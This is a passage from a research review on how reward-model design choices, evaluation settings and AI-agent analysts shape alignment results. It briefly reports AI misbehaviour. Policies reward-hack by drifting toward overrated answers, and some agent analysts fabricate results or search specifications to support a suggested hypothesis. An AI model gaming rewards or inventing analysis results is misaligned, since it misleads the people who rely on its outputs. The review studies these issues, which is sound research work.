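The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. DPO uses this formula for a policy and its own starting model, but it works for almost any two language models. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

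In practice, very rare tokens dominate the log ratio. Suppose a meaningless token has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama. Its log ratio is 13.8, while a real answer that rises from 30% to 60% has a log ratio of only 0.69. The team therefore weighted the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, p and q:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

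The meaningless token now scores 0.000007 and the real answer 0.31. To check the method, the team fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this version with the original, those ten words ranked highest.

In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. Because the weighting favours likely answers, these scores mostly reflect which word each model would give. They also cover only one question, to which "love" and "freedom" are obvious answers, so they don't show how large this difference is compared with others between the two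 families.

### The same pairs, two base models

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. All runs used the Bradley-Terry loss, the same learning rate and two passes through the data. They used all of Skywork's roughly 77,000 pairs and samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection.

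During the Skywork runs, the team saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary. The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy". The ranks of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

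The source of the pairs made little difference to the final gap between Llama and Gemma, but the number of pairs did. Christian and colleagues conclude that largely removing the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

That threshold is uncertain because only one sample size is above 100,000 and each result comes from a single model trained with a fixed seed. Training steps also rose with the number of pairs, from about 1,600 to 13,000. The Skywork runs make it harder to say what closed the gap, because their ranks settled after roughly 50,000 pairs and neither the remaining new pairs nor the second pass narrowed the gap further. The larger Unified Feedback sample may have contained something that Skywork's pairs lacked, or chance may have played a part.

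The result also doesn't extend to every base model. In an exploratory test, a reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap with the other models did not narrow during the Skywork run and, if anything, seemed to widen. The gap remained after 106,000 pairs.

Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The developer had added a loss term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and this term may also preserve the base model's preferences. Christian and colleagues say that confirming this would take a more targeted experiment. If the term does preserve those preferences, the effect of the base model depends on the loss, and an analyst who varied only one of them could misjudge the effects of both.

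The base model's leaning probably persists because ordinary preference pairs seldom contrast agency with communion. In the formatting experiments, a few hundred pairs that differed only in format were enough to create a preference. A similar number of pairs that contrast agency with communion might close the gap much faster than 100,000 general ones, but the team didn't test this.

Christian and colleagues also note that they trained only small models, tested one pair of values in the controlled runs, and used one-word answers, which are difficult to compare across vocabularies. They also don't know how a reward model inherits these preferences. Their conclusion that the choice of base model is a choice about values is well supported for Llama and Gemma, but the size of the effect on full-length answers is unknown.

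### Which base model is best depends on the data and the policy

Accuracy also depends on the base model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained about 120 reward models with different base models, preference data and training settings. In most of their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The table gives the best average score for each combination. Tulu 3 8B is an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the team used versions from three stages of its training.

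| Base model | Tulu pairs (270,000) | Skywork pairs (80,000) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Qwen scored lowest of the five base models when trained on Skywork's pairs alone and highest when trained on both datasets. A team that compared base models only on Skywork's data would have rejected the one that did best on the combined data, although it beat Llama there by only half a point.

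A base model's later training matters as well as its pretraining. With both datasets, a reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, while one built on the Instruct version scored 72.8. The two base models share all their pretraining, so the difference comes from what Meta did afterwards.

The best base model also depends on what the reward model is for. When Malik and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, those built on Llama Instruct did better than those built on Tulu. But when they used them to train a Tulu policy with reinforcement learning, the order reversed. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Llama-based reward models raised that average to between 54.5 and 56.4, while Tulu-based ones with lower benchmark scores raised it to about 60, provided they had trained on the Tulu pairs with correct labels. The team recommends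 copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

### Bradley-Terry or regression

The Bradley-Terry loss needs a comparison, but a reward model can also learn from ratings of single answers. In regression, the model predicts the rating itself, and training minimises

loss = (r(x, y) − rating)²

Datasets usually contain either ratings or comparisons, which makes it hard to compare the two methods fairly. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had raters score each answer for helpfulness and other qualities, then say which answer they preferred and how strongly.

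| Loss | RewardBench overall | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

All of these models used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Regression and the scaled loss, which gives more weight to strong preferences, differed by 0.3 points. That gap is smaller than the sampling error, which is about half a point per score on the benchmark's 2,985 tasks. The regular loss, which does not use preference strength, scored 1.5 points below regression. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method matters little as long as the loss uses everything the raters recorded.

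The two kinds of label contain different information. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the raters' combined judgment still favoured one answer. Regression trains the model to score such answers equally, while Bradley-Terry trains it to separate them. Wang and colleagues also dropped ties and contested pairs from the preferences, so their comparison can't show how the two methods handle those pairs.

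The scores are also on different scales. Regression scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, like the ratings, while the team's best model, which finished training with the scaled loss, scored the benchmark's answers from −33.5 to 2.7. A fair comparison of policies trained on the two kinds of scores would therefore need a different drift penalty for each.

### Twelve thousand runs

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) varied the loss along with other choices. The experiments combined six language models, two datasets, three ways of choosing which answers to compare, six rates of labelling error, four amounts of data, three kinds of reward model and five seeds. Multiplying these gives 12,960 runs.

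The runs took little compute because the reward models were small networks or decision trees that worked from numerical summaries of the text. The six language models wrote the answers, so varying them is different from varying a reward model's base model. Existing reward models supplied the labels, and the team added errors to these labels that were more likely when two answers had similar scores.

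Besides Bradley-Terry, the team tested a simple classifier that predicts from each answer alone whether it won its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the score. In the ten-rater example, B won 70% of its comparisons, A 60% and C 20%, so an ideal classifier would score them 0.85, 0.41 and −1.39. The pooled Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order, but its gap between B and A is 0.31 instead of 0.44. A classifier also doesn't account for what an answer was compared with, so an answer compared mostly with weak ones gets too high a score.

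Bradley-Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, but worse when more were. The best loss can therefore depend on whether the analyst has cleaned the labels.

The other interaction concerns comparisons between answers to different prompts, which almost no project collects. These comparisons helped a great deal when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, but made little difference when one was clearly better. Pairs drawn at random resembled the similar ones, so Sun and colleagues expect such pairs to be common in practice.

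This is close to a multiverse analysis, because the grid crosses the options with one another and repeats each combination with five seeds, so readers can separate the effects of choices from chance. But labelling error is a condition analysts face rather than choose, and the labels contain no real disagreement between people, because each dataset has one hidden true ranking.

Sun and colleagues also used performance as the outcome. They had each reward model pick the best of 500 answers and measured how highly the labelling model scored that pick. They argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, which is true for picking the best answer. But reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and their test can't detect differences in those gaps.

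### Training methods and political opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the training method and measured the models' values, although they trained policies instead of reward models. They chose survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They then built 11 datasets in which one group's share of the examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

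Three base models learned from these datasets through ordinary fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both in either order. All five sequences exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the training covered. If 70% of the examples came from one group, the trained model's answers matched that group's on more than 70% of the questions. The training sequence affected the size of this exaggeration more than the base model or the pair of groups did, and sequences ending in GRPO exaggerated least.

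The training method also determined how easily a policy lost a preference it already had. After a second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced data, Llama policies treated the two parties about equally, regardless of which one they had favored before. DPO on balanced data left them close to their earlier preference, and reversing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing examples.

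The experiment left the base models little room to differ, so the small effect of the base model need not conflict with the results on agency and communion. Liu and colleagues used balanced data for every stage before the last, so most models were nearly neutral when the final stage began. Every example also directly addressed the opinions that the team later tested. General preference data gives much less guidance on any one value, so what a model learned in pretraining probably matters more with that kind of data.

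### Differences by chance

The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* differed only in their output layers. The researchers partly trained one Gemma 2B reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze everything except the output layer, added nine more output layers and trained all ten. For a typical answer, the ten scores had a variance of about 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The score gaps between chosen and rejected answers also varied, so the models differed in more than the overall level of their scores.

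This setup could understate or overstate the role of chance. Real training runs also change the layers below the output, which were identical here. But fitting an output layer to fixed features with the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex problem, so separate runs can't get stuck in different local solutions. With enough varied data and enough training, all ten should end up with the same gaps, so the variation probably comes from their different starting values and from stopping early. Some of it may also be a difference in scale, which wouldn't change the order of answers.

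In earlier work, Eisenstein and colleagues varied whole models and found that reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed less than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Agreement fell further as a policy trained against one of them, especially when the drift penalty was weak. Combining the scores of five reward models made the policies more reliable, and helped more when the five had different pretraining seeds. But it couldn't correct errors that all five shared. For example, policies trained to write factual summaries still made them too short.

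Fixing the seed doesn't remove all random variation, because hardware can introduce small differences. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the overall score varied by roughly 0.004 across repeated training runs with one seed, about as much as across runs with five different seeds. The project's reward models were less stable on fine distinctions between answers, with a spread of 0.072 across seeds.

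Measures of bias may be more sensitive to the random seed than measures of ability. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained language models on the same instructions with three seeds. It reports that scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more across seeds than scores on a general knowledge test, and that averaging over the seeds gave more reliable results.

### How the effects compare

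Benchmark accuracy is the only common measure for most of these choices. The table uses results from Malik and colleagues, except those for the loss function, which come from Wang and colleagues, who used an easier benchmark.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, among five with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Preference pairs | 5.1 to 7.4 points |
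| Preference pairs | Base model | 3.4 to 9.6 points |
| Learning rate and number of passes | Base model and pairs | 13.7 points |
| Regular Bradley-Terry or regression | Base model, prompts and answers | 1.5 points |
| Nothing that the team lists | All listed settings | 0.9 and 1.0 points |

The last row shows the difference between repeated runs, based on only two pairs of runs with identical listed settings, which is very little evidence. Still, the differences between base models are several times larger. The effect of the loss is only slightly larger, although scores above 90 leave little room for improvement. The largest difference comes mostly from a learning rate that a careful developer would reject after a trial run. At that rate, extra passes through the data lowered accuracy, while at lower rates a second pass raised it.

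No such table is possible for values. None of these studies applied the word lists to reward models that differed only in the loss or only in the seed, so there are no loss or seed figures to compare with the 0.40 to 0.43 for agency and communion.

The closest substitute is a test by Malik and colleagues, who had their reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu each ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than the other reward models did. The preference was slight but statistically significant across reward models trained with different settings, and it appeared with both sources of preference data.

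## Robustness checks on published alignment evaluations

Analysts also make decisions when they evaluate a finished model, such as how to word the questions and score the answers. A robustness check repeats an evaluation with other defensible decisions to see whether the scores, the ranking of the models or the conclusion changes. If two models' safety scores drop from 90% and 80% to 85% and 75%, only the scores have changed. If the second model now scores higher than the first, the ranking has changed too. The conclusion can change even when every score stays the same, for example if a low score turns out to reflect the test more than the model.

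### Safety scores with and without a scaffold

Most safety benchmarks send a model a question and score the reply. Many products instead use a scaffold, software that calls the model several times and combines the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked whether scores measured without a scaffold still hold with one.

Six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and merges the results.

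The questions came from four sources. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth, XSTest with OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 answers. When the model answered directly, 75.9% of answers were safe.

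Gringras varied three decisions in the primary specification curve. The analysis used all four benchmarks, left out sycophancy, or left out both XSTest and OR-Bench. It included all six models, left out Opus, or left out DeepSeek. It either excluded answers that the scoring software could not read or counted them as unsafe. These choices give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications.

| Scaffold | Change in safe answers, main analysis | Specifications with a significant effect |
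|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 points | 12 of 18 |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 points | 15 of 18 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 points | 18 of 18 |

The map-reduce result was the most stable. Its odds ratio for a safe answer, compared with direct questions, ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. An exploratory specification curve varied nine decisions across five models, producing 384 specifications. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them, and its odds ratio was below 1 in 249 of those.

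The multi-agent result was much less stable. The main analysis found a slight decline in safety, but 74.2% of the exploratory specifications found a significant improvement. The direction depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. This scaffold lowered scores on BBQ by 7.6 points but raised them by 4.1 on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy. Without BBQ, the overall decline of 0.8 points would become a gain of about 2.3.

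None of the 18 primary specifications leaves out BBQ or TruthfulQA, so the primary curve could not show this. The curve also makes the map-reduce result look more robust than it is. Most of that effect comes from TruthfulQA, where scores fell by 19 points, and without it the overall decline would be 2 points or less. Leaving out TruthfulQA would be easy to defend, because Gringras included it as a control on which scaffolds should make no difference. Both curves cover only part of the original plan, which listed 29 decisions and called for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications.

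### Why the corrected standard errors were smaller

Gringras first calculated the standard errors for the primary curve as if every answer were independent. But each question went to up to six models in four set-ups, so answers to the same question are related. Gringras then recalculated the standard errors to allow for this. Of the 54 estimates (three scaffolds in 18 specifications), 13 changed from not significant to significant, all for ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold, and none changed the other way. For those two scaffolds together, the number of significant estimates rose from 14 to 27 out of 36.

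In the red-card study, the team that allowed for related observations reported a much wider interval. Here the correction narrowed the intervals, because each question appears on both sides of the comparison. If p_s and p_d are the shares of safe answers with and without the scaffold, then

Var(p_s − p_d) = Var(p_s) + Var(p_d) − 2 Cov(p_s, p_d)

Questions that are hard without the scaffold are usually hard with it, so the covariance is positive, and an analyst who ignores it overstates the uncertainty. For ReAct in the main analysis, the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +0.2 points if the analyst treats the answers as independent, and from −1.2 to −0.2 if the analyst groups them by question.

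The correction changed the standard errors but not the estimates. Whether the scaffolds have a statistically significant effect therefore depends on which standard errors are used. The practical conclusion is the same either way, because Gringras had decided in advance that differences within 2 points were too small to matter. The same correction applies when two reward models are tested on the same preference pairs, because treating their results as separate samples could hide a small but real difference.

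### When the test changes the meaning of a score

Gringras then looked for the cause of the map-reduce decline and found that the scaffold usually lost the answer options. The options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that splits the question, but in at most 5 inputs at any of the three positions where the model answers the parts. In a follow-up on BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, putting the options back recovered 40 to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The decline is real for anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold, but it is weak evidence that the scaffold makes models less safe. No specification could have revealed the missing options, since all of them used answers from the same version of the scaffold.

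Opposite effects on different models also largely cancelled out in the averages. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

In a separate experiment, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, where the models' ranking also changed.

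| Model | Not sycophantic, multiple choice | Not sycophantic, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

The experiment used only 70 sycophancy questions, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of question format from the effect of scoring method.

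The scoring method alone can reverse a finding. An earlier version of the study detected refusals with text-matching rules instead of the language-model judge specified in the original plan. One exploratory measure for DeepSeek fell by 14.2 points under those rules but rose by 3.6 with the judge. Gringras reports that the rules would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

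A specification curve also can't reveal errors that every specification shares. In a side test of commercial agent software, two products differed by 48 points on factual questions. The scoring code had counted the pronoun "I" at the start of long answers as the letter of an answer option. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, and fixing it cut the gap to 15 points.

One conflict of interest remains because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote much of the study's code and was also one of its subjects. Excluding Opus's results shrinks the map-reduce decline from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the two smaller effects are no longer significant. That analysis can't rule out subtler influences, such as prompts that happen to suit Opus, and Gringras asks for an independent replication using code written with a different model's help.

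### Cultural values that depend on the answer format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested a popular way of measuring whose values a model shares, by giving it a survey and comparing its answers with those of people in different countries. They put 180 questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data.

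The comparison shows that the layout of the survey could make a model appear to move from one country's values to another's. People also react to the order of options, but the team did not measure how far their answers shift under the same changes, so the comparison doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

In a second, less direct test, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist, and the models rated them. Asking for reasons before the rating strongly shifted the models' preferences between long-term and short-term orientation but barely changed their preferences about hierarchy. Some measured values are therefore much more stable than others, so checking one gives little information about the rest.

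Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued lives in the United States below those in China, and those in China below those in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues also re-tested this conclusion, comparing 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and again found unequal values. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

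Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice largely produced the preference. They may be right, but a neutral option can also hide a slight preference, as it did in the ten-rater example. A forced choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength, so it can't support the original description of the biases as "deeply ingrained". It is still unclear whether GPT-4o has a weak preference. The two studies also calculated their results differently, with Mazeika and colleagues fitting utility curves and Khan and colleagues averaging ratings.

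### The same reward model, scored twice

Technical settings that analysts rarely regard as choices can also change a result. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes one example. The RewardBench team's tool calculates how often a reward model agrees with the labels in any preference dataset. A user ran it three times with the same reward model on UltraFeedback, changing only the batch size, which is the number of texts the computer processes at once. Agreement was 42.9% with a batch size of 1, 47.6% with 2 and 48.0% with 3.

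The team traced the variation to several causes. The tool sometimes cut off the end of a long text, including the marker at which the reward model gives its score. The user had applied the wrong chat template, which is the formatting that shows a model where each speaker's turn begins. Processing texts in batches adds small rounding differences. The batching code for one type of model was also faulty, and it gave five identical texts scores between −1.98 and −2.74.

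Small errors matter most when the chosen and rejected answers have similar scores. For the reward model in the original complaint, the average gap between them was about −0.1. With the correct template and changes to how the tool cuts and pads texts, agreement ranged from 45.2% to 46.1% across four batch sizes. For a stronger reward model, with an average gap of 2.6, agreement ranged from 76.4% to 77.6%.

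Interconnects puts the unavoidable error at 1 to 3% for most results. The 1.5-point gap between regression and the regular Bradley-Terry loss in NVIDIA's comparison is within that range. Running both reward models with identical settings should cancel some of the error, but this doesn't happen when comparing scores from two different papers.

### From benchmark score to policy

Developers use benchmarks to choose a reward model, so a benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how good the trained policy will be. It predicts this well for one use of reward models and poorly for another.

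Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between a model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones, provided they matched the policy in two ways.

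One condition was that the reward model and the policy shared an origin, which is why the Llama-based reward models did badly with a Tulu policy. The other was that both were trained on similar prompts. Reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs did much worse when the policy was trained on prompts from the Tulu collection. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, which were good at predicting how well a reward model would pick answers but poor at predicting how well it would work in training.

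Unlike picking the best of 16 answers, training changes the model that writes them (the policy), which can then drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, and a fixed set of test pairs may contain no examples of it. In one case reported in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with 7 billion parameters led the policy to write longer and longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept their length stable. The paper concludes that a reward model's proneness to reward hacking matters more than its RewardBench score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of training.

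*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same policy, Qwen3-14B steadily improved it and RRM-32B made it collapse, although the reward rose in both runs.

The team suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it contained a list. So they calculated a fidelity score, which counts a choice as correct only if the model's reasons also match a reference explanation. Across their policies, fidelity correlated strongly with the results of training, while ordinary accuracy correlated weakly.

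This finding needs its own robustness check because it is based on only a few policies, including the collapsed one. The paper lists average results for six policies, all trained with reward models other than RRM-32B. Recalculating the correlations from those six gives different results.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, as published | Accuracy, six policies | Fidelity, as published | Fidelity, six policies |
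|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still beats ordinary accuracy on every benchmark, but by a much smaller margin, and six policies are too few to establish the difference. Most of accuracy's apparent failure comes from one reward model. That model still matters because developers want to predict such collapses. The evidence supports the conclusion that accuracy can miss a disastrous reward model, but not Lai and colleagues' broader conclusion that it is nearly useless for ranking ordinary ones. The fidelity score also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches.

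Other benchmarks may predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It reports that its scores correlate more strongly than those of other benchmarks with performance in both picking answers and PPO training.

These studies all measure how capable or helpful a policy becomes, but none tests whether a preference in the reward model, such as for "freedom" over "love", appears in the policy trained on it. A benchmark could predict capability perfectly and still miss such a preference.

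### Replication of AI safety research

A robustness check reuses or varies an existing evaluation, whereas a replication rebuilds the study. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, an online post, outlines plans for a full-time team to replicate empirical AI safety papers. It describes funding applications and a summer pilot but reports no results.

The team would first implement each paper from scratch as written, then check whether the effect is statistically significant, whether it is specific to one family of models, and whether the original researchers used a proper baseline. The author expects most replications to succeed with at most a couple of very minor issues, but warns that a replication can be just as wrong as the original. The author also thinks that a team looking for bad papers will judge papers to be bad even when they are sound.

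Readers of the post objected that AI companies probably test useful techniques internally before adopting them, and that any result important enough attracts critics anyway. The author replied that outsiders can't see internal tests, and that other researchers may have built on a mistake by the time critics arrive.

The strongest re-analyses of results from human preference data concern chatbot rankings, where removing two votes changed the top-ranked model. Gringras and Khan and colleagues worked with models' answers rather than human preference data. Findings about reward models' values would be good candidates for replication. For example, repeating the runs that trained small Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on the same preference pairs, with several seeds, would take fairly little compute.

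## Designing a multiverse or many-analyst study of a preference dataset

Nobody seems to have published a study that runs a full multiverse analysis on one human preference dataset, or gives the dataset to many independent teams, and then measures the values that the reward models learn. The closest experiments vary a few decisions together. Labour has been one obstacle, but AI agents can now do much of the work, and several experiments from 2026 tested how they do it.

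### AI agents as analysts

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents test one hypothesis for each of three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI coding tools, and American election surveys. Working alone, each agent chose variables and a statistical model, ran the code, and reported whether the results supported the hypothesis. The agents used four language models and five sets of instructions. Some instructions were neutral, some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and some told the agent to look for supporting results. The most extreme version told the agent to do this by openly searching through specifications.

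In trial runs, some agents had invented results or repeated published findings from memory. The team therefore had another AI system audit the full record of every run, and 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%) passed.

The valid runs still disagreed, and on the election surveys they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Agents told to search openly for support found it more often than agents told the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the coding trial. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The audit rejected 57% of runs with the most extreme instructions, compared with 21 to 23% of runs without an instruction to find support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in how often agents found support but did not close it.

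Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and 26 to 48% of the other analysts' runs. Sonnet may have done better work, or it may have been lenient towards its own style of analysis.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can be enough to change the results. They gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each of the 160 agents fitted 100 specifications over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

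On the immigration question, 42 human teams with known views had already analysed the same data. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028. Those of agents with the corresponding beliefs differed by 0.020, 72% of the human gap. The agents' gap was close to zero in the first round, then grew as they decided what to try next and again when they picked a result to report.

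A different AI model reviewed these reports and passed 86% of them, and a majority of three human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The experts agreed with one another only modestly, so a pass is weak evidence that an analysis is sound. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone who wants a particular answer can run a hundred attempts for about $168.

The same could happen with preference data. A developer who asks an agent to "remove the unreliable raters" suggests that disagreement is error, so the wording of the request is another analyst degree of freedom.

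### Whether agents choose as human experts would

AI agents can replace human experts in a many-analyst study only if they consider the same options. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents six hypotheses about stock-market data, following an earlier study with 164 human teams. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used relative changes, the method that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference.

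The agents' choices also depended on the language model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents built on Claude Sonnet used one statistic, while every agent built on Claude Opus used another. A group of agents built on one model may therefore produce far fewer independent analyses than there are agents.

Miao and colleagues report that about 80% of the human specifications in the immigration study used methods that their agents also used. But that figure compares only the type of statistical model, one of seven kinds of choice that the agents made. Bertran and colleagues also warn that language models may share blind spots from their training data.

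For preference data, it is unknown how much the choices agents suggest overlap with those human analysts make. A simple first test would be to have agents list the defensible ways to process a dataset, then compare the list with what documented projects did. If no agent suggests NVIDIA's method of averaging the three closest judgments, running more agents of the same kind will probably not help, and human experts would have to add the missing options.

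Letting agents confer does not solve the problem either. When Gao and Xiao's agents revised their work after AI reviews, their estimates stayed about as far apart as before. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, many copied them. Of those that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to the number of shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

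Gao and Xiao then divided the work differently, using four agents to reanalyse ten published papers. One agent listed the possible choices, and another rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid before any results existed. A third ran the specifications, and a fourth checked the code. The agents listed 1,857 options, rejected 281 and produced 1,755 estimates, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The effect usually had the same direction as in the original paper, but the share of specifications in which it was also significant ranged from 0 to 78% across papers.

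They also measured how much each decision mattered. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of specifications that used the published definition of the outcome, but only 2% of those that used an alternative.

This method suits preference data better than a crowd of agents because it produces a list of options and reasons that people can inspect and correct. The checks were also useful. For example, the reviewing agent noticed that another agent had labelled an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomisation test. The procedure would have produced plausible but wrong numbers.

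### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could have run on the same data. They call it the m-value, for "multiverse value". Let D be the data, A one complete set of analysis decisions, T(D, A) its result, and Π a probability distribution over acceptable sets of decisions. For a reported result t₀,

m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ P[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], P[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

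where A is drawn from Π. A p-value concerns what would happen if the data changed and the analysis stayed the same. An m-value concerns what would happen if the analysis changed and the data stayed the same.

To estimate the m-value, Miao and colleagues had agents with opposing and neutral beliefs run many specifications, logged every one, and removed those that failed review. They then calculated the share of remaining results at least as low as the reported one and the share at least as high, and doubled the smaller share, p. If K specifications were independent draws, the standard error of p would be √(p(1 − p)/K). Because each agent produced about 100 related specifications, the team resampled whole runs to measure the uncertainty. A result drawn at random from Π is equally likely to have any m-value between 0 and 1, so 5% of such results would have an m-value below 0.05.

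For the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 usable specifications for about $100. The middle 95% of their estimates covered a range of 0.040, while the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide, so the choice of analysis added much more uncertainty than sampling did. Of 897 results from the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. That share was 40% among the human teams' statistically significant results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

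Miao and colleagues take this excess as a sign of selective reporting, but differences in how standard errors were handled could also explain it. Their agents checked and repaired the standard errors in the reference set, while the human results seem to have been used as reported. A team that treated related observations as independent, as one did in the red-card study, could get an extreme test statistic without reporting selectively. A small m-value shows that a result is far from those the agents produced, and human experts might have produced different ones.

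### A grid for MultiPref

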